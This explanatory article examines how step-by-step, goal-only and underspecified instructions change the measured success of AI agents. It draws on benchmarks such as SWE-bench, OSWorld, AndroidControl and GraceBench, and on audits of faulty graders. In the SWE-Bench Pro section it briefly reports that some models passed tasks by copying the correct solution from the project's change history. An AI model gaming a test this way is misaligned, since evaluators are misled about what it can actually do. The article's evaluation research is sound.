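# How the level of detail in task instructions changes the measured success of AI agents

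## What instruction levels are and why benchmarks use them

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in an environment over many steps, using tools, code or a screen. It might order a meal through a phone app, fix a bug in a company's software or steer a robot around a kitchen. Researchers measure how well agents work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Each task has a starting environment, an instruction in ordinary language and a grader, which is the program, test suite or judge that decides whether the agent succeeded. The success rate is the share of runs that the grader marks as successful.

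Most benchmarks have one instruction per task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, which discusses tests of real and simulated household robots. Even a suite built for variety mainly changes conditions such as lighting and keeps the wording fixed. Some benchmarks have several instructions for the same task, ranging from a list of every tap to a statement of the goal alone. These versions are instruction levels, and the difference in success between two of them, for the same agent on the same tasks, is the level gap. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks with full directions and 50 with only the goal has a gap of 30 points. The meaning of that gap depends on what the shorter instruction leaves out.

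### One task, four instructions

Suppose someone wants a phone alarm at 6 a.m. every Saturday. The phone already has an alarm, but it rings at 7 and only on weekdays. When the agent stops, the grader looks in the clock app for an active alarm that rings at 6 a.m., on Saturdays, every week. The agent could receive any of these instructions:

| Version | Instruction | What the agent must supply |
|---|---|---|
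| Step-by-step | "Open Clock. Tap Alarm, then the plus sign. Set the time to 6:00 AM. Tap Repeat, choose Saturday and save." | Finding and pressing the right buttons |
| Goal-only | "Set an alarm for 6 a.m. every Saturday." | The steps |
| Underspecified | "Set an alarm for every Saturday." | The steps and the hour |
| Misdirected | "I slept through my 6 a.m. Saturday alarm again. Turn the alarm volume up." | The steps and the real problem: no Saturday alarm exists |

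The step-by-step and goal-only instructions contain the same three requirements, which are conditions the result must meet to pass grading. The goal-only instruction leaves out only the directions, which a capable agent can work out because the plus sign and the Repeat menu are on the screen. The underspecified instruction leaves out the hour, which skill with the clock app cannot supply. The agent has to find the hour elsewhere (perhaps in a calendar entry for an early train), ask for it, or guess. An agent that guesses from the weekday alarm will pick 7 and fail.

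An agent that follows the misdirected instruction literally turns up the volume but does not wake the user. In its main test setting, *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents customer requests that may name the wrong problem.

An instruction can leave out the steps (how to do the task) or the requirements (what counts as having done it). The two vary independently. For example, "Open Clock, tap the plus sign, choose a time, tap Repeat, choose Saturday and save" lists every step but omits the alarm time.

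A test from *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of vague business requests, helps separate requirements from choices of method. A missing fact counts as a requirement if it changes the scoring or a rule that the result must obey. Whether the customer measures error in absolute or relative terms counts. Which Python library the agent should use does not, because nobody scores it, and neither does the number of rows in a file that the agent can open. For a whole instruction, Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, offers a rule of thumb drawn from building tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If two experts read the instruction and each write a grader from it, any result that passes one grader should pass the other. The goal-only alarm instruction meets that standard, but the underspecified one does not, since one expert might accept any hour and the other might insist on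 8.

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the distinction for phone agents. If *U* is the set of the user's requirements and *S* is the content of the instruction, the gap *G* = *U* − *S* is the set of requirements that the instruction omits. In the paper's example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. A Detailed instruction states all of these requirements and the path through the app's screens. A Standard instruction omits the path but still states every requirement, so *G* is empty. An Incomplete instruction ("Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app") leaves out the drink and the ice preference. An Ambiguous instruction ("Order a hamburger meal") also leaves the main item unspecified.

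This separation is cleaner than in most benchmarks, but the wording still blurs it a little. The Standard version of the order tells the agent to search for the meal, select the drink, add the item to the cart and pay, in the right order. Instructions can leave out steps to different degrees. Many benchmarks go further and remove both the procedure and the rules, calling the result a harder level. Readers can't tell from the gap between levels on such a benchmark whether an agent failed to plan or failed to learn a rule.

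### Why researchers write several levels

Benchmarks use instruction levels mainly to diagnose failures, because a single success rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. An agent that fails even with full directions probably has trouble reading the screen or hitting the right button. One that succeeds with directions but fails with the goal alone probably has trouble working out the route. If it manages the goal-only version but fails once the hour is missing, it did not notice the gap or did not fill it. Sun and colleagues call these abilities execution, planning and interaction, and designed their four levels to measure them separately. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower comparison, using a concise and a detailed instruction for each of 169 tasks in ten phone apps. Both versions have the same goal and differ only in how fully they describe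 the steps.

Comparing scores between instruction levels can show which ability an agent lacks only if nothing but the instruction changes and the extra text helps only with that ability. Directions often fail the second condition. "Walk to the coffee maker on the right" gives the robot a step and also tells it where the coffee maker is, so a robot that does better with that sentence may have needed help with planning, with locating the coffee maker, or with both.

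Researchers also want tests that resemble real requests. Bercovich observes that very few people write a full page of precise requirements before giving work to an agent, and that when such a page exists, an AI has usually written it. *RealSWE* (2026) examined real requests using 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The researchers excluded prompts that the users had not written themselves, including 523 plans generated by Claude Code, and kept 718. They then compared the information in those prompts with that in the task texts of two standard coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

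Realism justifies only some omissions. Bercovich describes task writers who start with an instruction that works and delete words until the agent fails, and he argues that this does not make the task hard in an interesting way. He suggests restoring the disputed fact and running the task again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew that one fact. This check compares two instruction levels, and it applies equally to benchmarks that remove requirements on purpose. Their designers have to show that the agent could have found the missing fact elsewhere.

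Instruction levels also have a more practical use when agents are weak. If every agent scores zero, the benchmark cannot rank them or measure progress, but easier versions of the same tasks may allow some of them to score above zero. This mattered a good deal when agents could barely finish any tasks, and it shaped several of the early designs.

### Where instruction levels came from

The idea of controlled instruction levels came from robotics. In *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (2017), Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues started from the way people vary the detail of their instructions at work. Someone training a forklift driver will say "Grab a pallet" and, within half a minute, "Tilt back a little bit." They showed online workers videos of ten tasks in a simulated house, where a robot moves between coloured rooms and pushes furniture,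 and asked for commands at a fine, medium or coarse level. "Go three down, four over, two up" is a fine command, while "Go to the green room" is a coarse one. They collected 3,047 commands and trained language models to translate each into a formal goal, which a separate planner carried out.

The translation worked when training and test commands came from the same level and broke down when they did not:

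| Training commands | Correct on fine | Correct on medium | Correct on coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 77.67% | 28.05% | 23.26% |
| Medium | 32.79% | 82.99% | 74.65% |
| Coarse | 14.19% | 58.62% | 87.91% |

A model trained on all three levels together reached 80.46% overall. These figures measure whether the model interpreted the command correctly, not whether the robot finished the job. More detail does not necessarily make a command easier. The coarse-trained model did far worse on detailed commands than on brief ones because its training included no detailed commands.

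Task success entered the picture with ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household chores. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ALFRED*, had workers watch a video of a chore, write one instruction for each segment and then sum up the whole in a goal sentence such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker." The result was 25,743 pairs of a goal and its directions, for chores that take 50 actions on average. They tested a neural network that received both texts, then variants that received less:

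| Text the model received | Success in rooms seen in training | Success in new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Goal only | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Directions only | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Goal and directions | 2.1% | 0.5% |

The model did no better with the goal sentence than with no language. Directions helped in familiar rooms, where the model succeeded in 2.7% of test cases, or about 41 of 1,533. They hardly helped in new rooms, and Shridhar and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar scenes and objects. The gain from directions shrank from 2.6 percentage points to 0.3 because the model was too poor at the other parts of the task for directions to matter, not because it had become better at planning. People given the same tasks in new rooms succeeded 91% of the time.

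Shridhar and colleagues call the goal sentences underspecified, so the comparison may reflect missing requirements as well as missing steps. ALFRED is still in use, and *AgentSpec* (2026) uses seven of its tasks to compare the software that turns a model into an agent.

AndroidControl is a dataset for phone agents that pairs the goal of each task with instructions for the individual steps. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, using 15,283 human demonstrations in 833 Android apps. An annotator first typed the goal, such as "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am", and then, before every action, a short instruction for that action, such as "add a new alarm" or "set the hours to 6". Li and colleagues told annotators to make the goals detailed enough to leave no ambiguity. AndroidControl is therefore an early, large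 example of a dataset whose less detailed instructions leave out the steps but keep the task's requirements.

Li and colleagues' best model, which they had trained further on the demonstrations, chose the right action 71.5% of the time when given only the goal and 86.6% of the time when also given the instruction for the current step. The gap was wider on app categories absent from its training, at 57.4% against 76.8%. Testing both ways also revealed a difference between two set-ups without that extra training, one built on Google's PaLM 2L and the other on GPT-4 Turbo. They scored 56.7% and 55.0% with the step instruction, but 19.5% and 42.1% with the goal alone. Li and colleagues attribute the GPT-4 Turbo result partly to a prompt that makes the model reason about the goal before it acts.

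These are accuracies for single actions, and small differences compound over a task. If each action succeeds or fails independently, as Li and colleagues assume for a similar calculation, an agent with 71.5% accuracy has a 19% chance of getting five actions in a row right, while one with 86.6% accuracy has a 49% chance. The 15-point gap per action thus becomes a 30-point gap on a five-action task. Some of the gap may come from the grading, however, because the grader accepts only the action the annotator took. Step instructions reveal the annotator's route, whereas an agent given only the goal may choose a different valid route and get no credit for it. Researchers still report both settings. *SE-GA* (2026), for example, treats step instructions as a test of executing instructions and goal-only instructions as a test of planning.

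*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) presents each of 341 office workflows in two ways. The workflows run on ServiceNow, a platform large companies use for internal requests. In the explicit version, the agent receives a chat message listing what to do. For one expense task, it must open the list of expense lines, filter it by a given code and delete the duplicates, keeping one of each. In the ticket version, the message is just "Please complete the following task." A ticket on the screen refers the agent to an article in the company's knowledge base that contains the rules for handling expenses.

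GPT-4o completed 3.0% of the explicit tasks and none of the ticket tasks. A variant that also received screenshots completed 3.8% of the explicit tasks and none of the ticket tasks, and three other models scored zero on both. Human testers, most of them new to the platform, succeeded on 93.9% of each kind. The models' scores differed only on the explicit tasks, and the differences were small. GPT-4o's 3.0% represents seven of 235 test cases, all in the category that tests memory for details.

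The ticket version also removes both the steps and a requirement, "Delete duplicates, keeping one", from the instruction. An agent could fail because it cannot plan the work, never opens the article, or reads the article and forgets the rule. The difference between 3.0% and zero does not show how much each cause contributes. Boisvert and colleagues saw agents go wrong at the very start of ticket tasks, for example by trying to edit locked fields in the ticket itself.

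Level numbers can't be compared across benchmarks because they run in opposite directions. L0 is the most detailed instruction in FDE-Gym, but L1 is the least detailed in *ICAE-Bench*, a coding benchmark by Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026). Arumugam and colleagues also used L0 for their most detailed commands. In WorkArena++, L2 is the explicit version and L3 is the ticket version, while L1 is a separate set of simpler tasks. Terms such as step-by-step, goal-only and underspecified are safer than numbers because they describe what the agent has and lacks.

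## Keeping the grading fair when the instruction gets shorter

Comparing instruction levels requires the same environment and grader at each level, so that any difference in score comes from the wording. In FDE-Gym, Yang and colleagues keep the workspace, the simulated customer staff and the grading criteria identical across all four levels. All versions of a coding task in *RealSWE* share one reference fix.

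Using a separate grader for each version of the instruction would spoil the comparison, since a lower score could then come from stricter marking. But designers usually write a fixed grader for the full instruction, so it still checks for details they have cut from the shorter versions.

Grading is fair when the grader passes exactly the results that a reasonable reader of the instruction would accept. Removing steps from the instruction doesn't change which results are acceptable, so grading stays fair as long as the grader checks only the result. Removing a requirement makes more results acceptable, but the grader doesn't accept them. For example, without the hour, the alarm instruction allows any time on Saturday, but the grader still passes only 6 a.m.

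Suppose three alarm times are equally plausible, nothing on the phone favours any of them, and the grader accepts only one. An agent that sets alarms correctly 90% of the time will then score 30% on average, and one that does so 60% of the time will score 20%. Both lose points because they have to guess the time, and the difference between them shrinks from 30 points to 10. Running the task more often makes the scores more precise but doesn't remove the effect of guessing.

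### Graders that check unstated details

The best-documented example is SWE-bench, a 2023 coding benchmark drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a user's report of a problem and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. Those tests come from the developers' fix, which often followed a discussion that the agent never sees. In one report, a user points out that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores a setting called "copy". To pass, the agent must make the library warn users that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words the developers chose, even though the report doesn't mention a warning.

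OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of them. Three people rated each task, and the harshest rating counted. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3%, which it admits was probably too many, and released 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best result rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. An easier mix of tasks explains part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the original benchmark had been understating what agents could do.

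The screening missed many faulty tasks. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. One set of tests imports a function named "get_annotation", a name that is not in the instruction, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before the tests run.

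GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these tasks, even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. One depends on an unstated parameter, "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of the web framework Django. Unfair tasks can therefore distort rankings as well as lower scores, because they favour models that have seen the solution in training.

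In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to make grading fairer by changing the task wording. Human writers gave each task a list of requirements based on the tests and, where relevant, named the functions and classes that the tests call. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with these additions and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 22.7% and 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the tests rejecting valid solutions, since agents write more varied code when they have fewer constraints.

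That is probably only part of the explanation, because the additions also help the agent do the work. One task is to add Google Books as a new data source to Open Library, an online book catalogue. A requirement names the file and the variable where the new source must appear. This detail prevents a mismatch with the tests, but it also shows the agent where to make a change. We can't tell from the two scores which failures were valid solutions that the tests rejected and which were solutions that went wrong for lack of that guidance.

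The additions did not make the grading reliable either. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An AI-assisted review found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and a separate review by human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some instructions still omitted requirements, and others contradicted the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instruction asks for one space but whose hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly will fail.

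Broken tasks don't necessarily lower scores, however. The top score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of tasks were broken, the sound ones could contribute at most 72.6 points, so at least 7.7 points came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests weak enough to pass incomplete work. According to The Decoder, some models also copied the correct solution from the project's change history.

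### Rewrites that change the task

A shorter instruction can be clear and still describe a different task. Deleting "every" from "Set an alarm for 6 a.m. every Saturday" leaves "Set an alarm for 6 a.m. Saturday", which is a request for a single alarm. The grader still checks for a weekly alarm, so it will fail an agent that understood the shorter instruction correctly.

Lengthening an instruction carries the same risk. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* when they clarified the instructions of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They gave GPT-5 each instruction, a screenshot of the starting state and the grading code, and asked it to add any requirement that the grader checked but the instruction omitted, without making the task trivial. They did not change the graders. Three agents then ran each task three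 times with each version of the instruction.

The researchers also tested the original instructions with up to five retries after a failure. In one condition, the agent retried without being told what had gone wrong. In the other, a simulated user with access to the grading information explained the mismatch. The table gives average success rates.

| Agent | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries without explanation | Retries with explanation |
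|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Clarifying the instructions raised GPT-5's success rate by 10.5 points and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs from 45.4% to 57.6%. The other two agents gained less. GPT-5 did better with one attempt at a clear instruction than with several at the original. Kimi gained more from retries than from clarification, although a retry also gives the agent another chance to guess what an unclear instruction means.

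Many OSWorld graders accept little variation in the answer. One instruction asks the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet, using his Google Scholar page, and the grader compares the new row with a stored answer, character for character. Agents failed every time with the original wording and succeeded every time with the clarified one. But besides the required columns, the clarified instruction gives the address of the page and tells the agent to open the first publication and copy the link shown there. Those are steps, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the restored requirements.

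The researchers had to correct 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, because 20 had made the task impossible and five had made it trivial. In one case, the user wanted a dim picture made brighter, but GPT-5 rewrote the instruction as a request to darken it, apparently because the name of a grading function was misleading. Another rewrite, for a task to find the forum topic with the most replies, included that topic's web address, which was the answer.

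One rewrite that remained after the corrections is more debatable. In the original task, a user asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but a faulty grader passes only a document with exactly three entries. The rewrite changes the number requested to three, and success went from none of three runs to all three. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count this as better alignment between instruction and grader. The two do match better, but the user wanted five addresses, and repairing the grader would have kept the original task.

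### Environments that fill the gap

The environment can also supply what the instruction omits. If the clock app opens with 6:00 already selected, leaving out the hour doesn't make the task harder. The hint is often subtler in office tasks, where a folder prepared for the task shows which documents matter.

Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured how much such a folder helps an agent. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's donated records, and two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events in its history. In one condition, the agent could open everything the employee in that job could see, which for some jobs meant 775 files. In the other, it received only the seven to eleven items that one of the experts picked for the task. Both conditions used the same instruction and grading criteria.

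| Agent | Criteria passed with all the employee's files | Criteria passed with an expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% |

Across 192 runs, the selection raised the average from 68.0% to 76.7%, mainly because agents didn't have to search for the evidence they needed. They had read that evidence for 72.8% of criteria with the full files and for 90.4% with the selection. When they had read it, they passed at almost the same rate in both conditions (84.2% and 82.7%).

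Hua and Lian did not vary the instruction, so they did not measure how its level of detail affects success, but their result suggests how an environment could hide that effect. Telling the agent which report to use helps a lot when there are 775 files but hardly at all when there are nine. Agents might therefore do well with short instructions on a benchmark with tidy folders but struggle with the same instructions on an employee's real drive.

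Switching between the two experts' selections for the same task also changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the difference between the best and worst agents on the full files. On one task both selections lowered scores, possibly because the experts had left out records that put the evidence in context. Because there were only eight tasks, all from one company, the size of the overall gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6 points.

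### The dispute over the default level

Most benchmarks will go on using one instruction per task, so designers have to decide how much detail to include. Bercovich argues for short instructions that state the final goal first and let the agent choose the method. Every additional word can introduce an ambiguity or a detail that the tests fail to check. He considers long lists of steps a common form of overspecification, and would cut only the steps while keeping the requirements.

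Deng and colleagues argue for full specification. Their main results come from agents that receive the problem statement, the requirements and the interface, a setting they describe as free "of any ambiguity". They acknowledge that this tests whether an agent can carry out a well-described change, but not whether it can resolve an unclear one. The benefit is that a failure is easier to attribute to the agent. They too want the requirements to describe behaviour without prescribing an implementation, so neither side favours step-by-step instructions.

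Fully specifying a task makes it less realistic. *RealSWE* found that 88% of real requests to coding agents contained little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of benchmark tasks. A fully specified task also can't measure whether the agent can discover what a user forgot to mention. When writers derive requirements from existing tests, they tend to include file and function names that a customer would never specify, which leaves the agent less design work.

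A shorter instruction makes grading harder because it can allow several approaches, and the grader must accept all of them. If the designer overlooks one, the grader will fail an agent that succeeds with it. Bercovich describes finding these approaches as a process of discovery, in which designers run agents, see what they try and change the grader to accept other valid solutions. He concedes that making the instruction more specific is usually simpler.

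The remaining disagreement is about what a competent worker would know without being told. Bercovich recalls an AI judge that rated an instruction insufficient because a test assumed people are less than three metres tall, which nobody needs to state. Cases are harder when a reviewer finds a fact missing and the task's author replies that it is standard in the field. Bercovich would make the author cite an authoritative source. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code so that they could distinguish ambiguities that nearby code resolves from facts that nobody could reasonably infer.

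The most defensible default for a general-purpose benchmark is an instruction that states all the requirements and none of the steps. Versions that withhold requirements are useful as a separate test, as long as the agent can get the missing facts from the environment, from common practice or by asking.

### Checks for each version

Before running any agent, a designer can go through the grading code and check that the agent could find out about every condition it tests at the given instruction level. The exact warning text in the scikit-learn task would fail this check. The designer should also confirm that the grader is consistent with everything the instruction states, which would have caught the missing space in the Open Library task.

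Each version of the instruction also needs its own proof that it is solvable, because a solution to the full version may start from a fact that the short one omits. Bercovich asks task authors for a complete path from the instruction to the accepted answer, and he is suspicious of reference solutions that go straight to the answer without investigating anything. Yang and colleagues add score limits so that doing nothing, following the request literally or taking a shortcut can't score as well as a proper solution.

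If agents still fail, Bercovich suggests a trial run with an overspecified instruction that names the method and adds hints. If the agent then passes, the difficulty lay in choosing an approach. If it still fails, the grader is worth checking. Trial runs can also show which omissions matter, and *LHAW* (2026) uses them to sort shortened tasks into outcome-critical, divergent and benign.

Designers should compare versions task by task, because an average can hide a few broken rewrites. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found their broken rewrites by looking for tasks that went from consistent success to consistent failure, or the reverse, and then reading the records of those runs. Designers should also be suspicious when many runs give the same wrong answer, because the agent may be interpreting the instruction in a sensible way that the grader doesn't accept.

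A designer can check whether the environment helps the agent by running the task with no instruction, as the ALFRED researchers did. Any success then comes from something other than the instruction. Hua and Lian recommend having a second person assemble the materials and then running the agents again, which takes more work.

AI models can do some of this checking on a large scale. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks each task's instruction, environment and grading code for faults. It found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. In mathematics and science, where grading mostly compares the response with a stored answer, about two thirds of the faults were in the instructions. The tool is a first pass and can't replace human review. On Terminal-Bench 2, it clearly identified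 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had found independently, and missed or only partly matched the other seven.

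## Leaving out the steps: agents that operate phones and computers

Removing only the directions from an instruction keeps the grading fair, and should lower the scores of agents that depend on directions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on phones with GraceBench, their benchmark from *How GUI Agents Fail*. The eleven models they tested succeeded 639 times with detailed instructions and 655 times with concise ones. The directions kept agents closer to a known route, and their effect on success varied considerably between models.

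### A map of each app's screens

GraceBench covers ten apps, including TikTok, the Chinese map service Amap and the reading app Fanqie Novel. Before writing any tasks, Zhang and colleagues mapped the apps. An AI agent explored each one on a phone, recording the screens it reached and the actions that led there. It did not make payments, place orders or take other risky actions. Each map shows distinct screens as points and the actions that lead from one to another as arrows. The researchers merged duplicates and reviewed the maps by hand, which left 2,909 screens and 3,116 arrows.

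Each task has a starting screen and a target screen. The researchers extracted the part of the map that connects the two, keeping alternative routes and dropping detours. They then wrote two instructions. The detailed one lists each action on a single route that a person has verified. The concise one states the goal and any necessary constraints. In an invented example for a reading app, the concise version might be "Open the table of contents of *Journey to the West*," and the detailed version "Tap the search box, type *Journey to the West*, open the first result and tap Contents."

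The agents work on real Android phones. They see screenshots, the instruction and a history of the run so far, and can take up to 15 actions to finish a task. The verified routes average seven steps, including launching the app, so a typical task leaves room for several mistakes, though the longest route takes all 15 steps. Each model tried each task once with each instruction, for a total of 3,718 runs.

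An AI evaluator matches the video of each run to the map and decides whether the agent succeeded. It also measures the route in two ways. Path completion is the share of the task's required screen changes that the agent made. Deviation is the share of its actions that took it off the relevant part of the map, ignoring pauses and the final announcement that it has finished. If the novel task requires four screen changes and the agent makes three, its path completion is 75%. If one of its five actions opens an unrelated page, its deviation is 20%.

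### What the directions changed

Agents succeeded on 34.4% of tasks with detailed instructions and 35.2% with concise ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Detailed instructions raised path completion by 3.0 points and cut deviation by 5.2 points. The gain in path completion came mainly from longer tasks, at 5.0 points when the verified route had more than six steps and 0.8 points on shorter routes.

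In the table, each cell gives the result with detailed instructions first and with concise instructions second.

| Model | Success | Path completion | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% / 63.9% | 73.9% / 62.6% | 12.2% / 18.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.8% / 62.7% | 73.0% / 66.8% | 7.4% / 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.1% / 49.7% | 61.5% / 52.2% | 18.6% / 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.5% / 41.4% | 61.0% / 51.6% | 13.5% / 21.3% |
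| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.7% / 30.8% | 54.3% / 50.3% | 19.3% / 24.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 32.5% / 37.9% | 44.7% / 54.4% | 15.9% / 21.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 27.2% / 30.8% | 43.9% / 40.4% | 21.1% / 21.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23.7% / 18.9% | 40.4% / 33.6% | 22.9% / 29.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 16.6% / 23.7% | 44.0% / 43.9% | 33.1% / 38.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10.1% / 15.4% | 29.6% / 36.4% | 51.5% / 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.1% / 12.4% | 18.0% / 19.0% | 39.6% / 46.5% |

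The average change was near zero because six models completed more tasks with concise instructions and four completed fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 108 with either kind. The four that declined lost 34 successes in total, half of them from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which fell from 87 tasks to 70. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B rose from 28 to 40. The effect on deviation was much more consistent, as every model except UI-TARS-1.5-7B strayed more often when it had only the goal.

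### Why success and path-following can move apart

Success depends on the final screen, and an agent can get there without making all the required screen changes. In the invented example, an agent that opened the novel from the bookshelf and never used the search box would succeed with low path completion. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit this pattern, with path completion dropping by 11.3 points and success staying the same. Path completion also favors the detailed instruction, which describes a route that the researchers have already checked against the map. An agent that follows this instruction will score well, so a higher score doesn't show better planning.

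Deviation is a fairer measure, since the evaluator accepts any route on the relevant part of the map. With 15 actions available for seven steps, an agent can often deviate or loop and still finish, so these mistakes often don't lower the success rate. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51.2% included at least one deviation or loop. Deviations occurred in 36.8% of the successful runs with detailed instructions and 46.1% of those with concise ones.

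With directions, Qwen3.8-Max completed more of the path than without them (43.9% against 40.4%) but succeeded less often (27.2% against 30.8%). This is possible because an agent that makes three of four correct moves gets partial credit for path completion, but still fails the task if the missing move was the last.

The measure that matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a weekly alarm will hardly care that the agent opened the wrong menu first. Zhang and colleagues also consider software testing, where engineers collect logs and performance data during the run and stray actions contaminate them. A wrong action matters even more if the agent can't undo it.

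On AmbiBench, the phone benchmark with four levels of clarity, Sun and colleagues found that the agent AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks and 81.3% of the key steps when given Detailed instructions, but 44.5% of its actions were redundant. They conclude that it succeeded partly by trial and error, even though the instructions listed the steps. They report that success fell sharply at the levels that omit requirements. This fits with GraceBench, where omitting only the steps made little difference on average.

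### What could explain the differences between models

Some of the differences may be luck, because GraceBench has only one run for each combination of model, task and instruction. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that a GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries but only about 36% on all ten. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's rise from 10.1% to 15.4% on GraceBench is an increase from 17 tasks to 26, and nobody has repeated the runs to see how much such counts vary. Zhang and colleagues' error margins account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs.

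Even taken at face value, the results in the table don't fit several simple explanations. A model's overall strength doesn't predict whether it needs detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same with them, but one lost 2.4 points without them and the other lost 10.1. Model family doesn't predict it either, since two of the three Qwen models improved with concise instructions and the third got worse. UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, the two models specialised for operating screens, both did better with concise instructions. They may have been trained largely on short goals, but that wouldn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a general-purpose model, improved by about as much as UI-TARS.

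The route measures give a little more detail on individual models. Without directions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed less of the path and strayed more, as expected of an agent that had relied on them. UI-TARS made less progress along the path with directions than without, so its problem was not that it followed the route and then missed the final screen. Qwen3.8-Flash showed the same pattern. GUI-Owl got equally far with both instructions, but with the detailed one it deviated less and finished 12 fewer tasks.

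GraceBench doesn't test why step-by-step directions might lower an agent's success rate. A model may lose its place in a long list of steps, or keep trying a step that doesn't work on the current screen. It may also perform poorly on text unlike its training data, as Arumugam and colleagues' language models did with robot commands. To separate these causes, researchers could give the same directions one at a time, or pad the concise instruction to the length of the detailed one.

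The measurements also have weaknesses for the two models with the most surprising results, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl. Both ran as compressed 8-bit versions on a separate computer, which could have lowered their scores at both levels of detail but wouldn't by itself explain why concise instructions worked better. Human experts checked the evaluator's route labels for 3,487 steps and largely agreed with them (0.77 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But they didn't check its verdicts on success, and the sample included no runs by these two models because their videos were missing.

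### Live tests that add a tutorial

Other researchers start from a complete goal and add directions to it. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) paired tutorials with 360 everyday desktop tasks from OSWorld and 169 tasks in specialised scientific software from the ScienceBoard benchmark. For 110 of the everyday tasks, a person found a tutorial online and followed it to confirm that it worked. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other tutorials using web searches and the task's first screen. The agents ran each task three times with the tutorial and three times without. The results below for everyday tasks are from runs limited to 50 actions.

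| Model | Software | Goal only | Goal and tutorial | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Everyday | 34.5% | 45.6% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Everyday | 44.9% | 51.7% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Everyday | 65.7% | 68.2% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Scientific | 14.8% | 36.1% | 21.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Scientific | 29.0% | 44.2% | 15.2 |

In these results, directions helped every model, and on everyday software they helped the weakest model most. On GraceBench, by contrast, the three weakest models did worse with directions. Familiarity with the software may partly explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that tutorials help most where a model lacks prior knowledge, which would explain the large gains in scientific software. Models may already know how people search and browse in apps as popular as TikTok.

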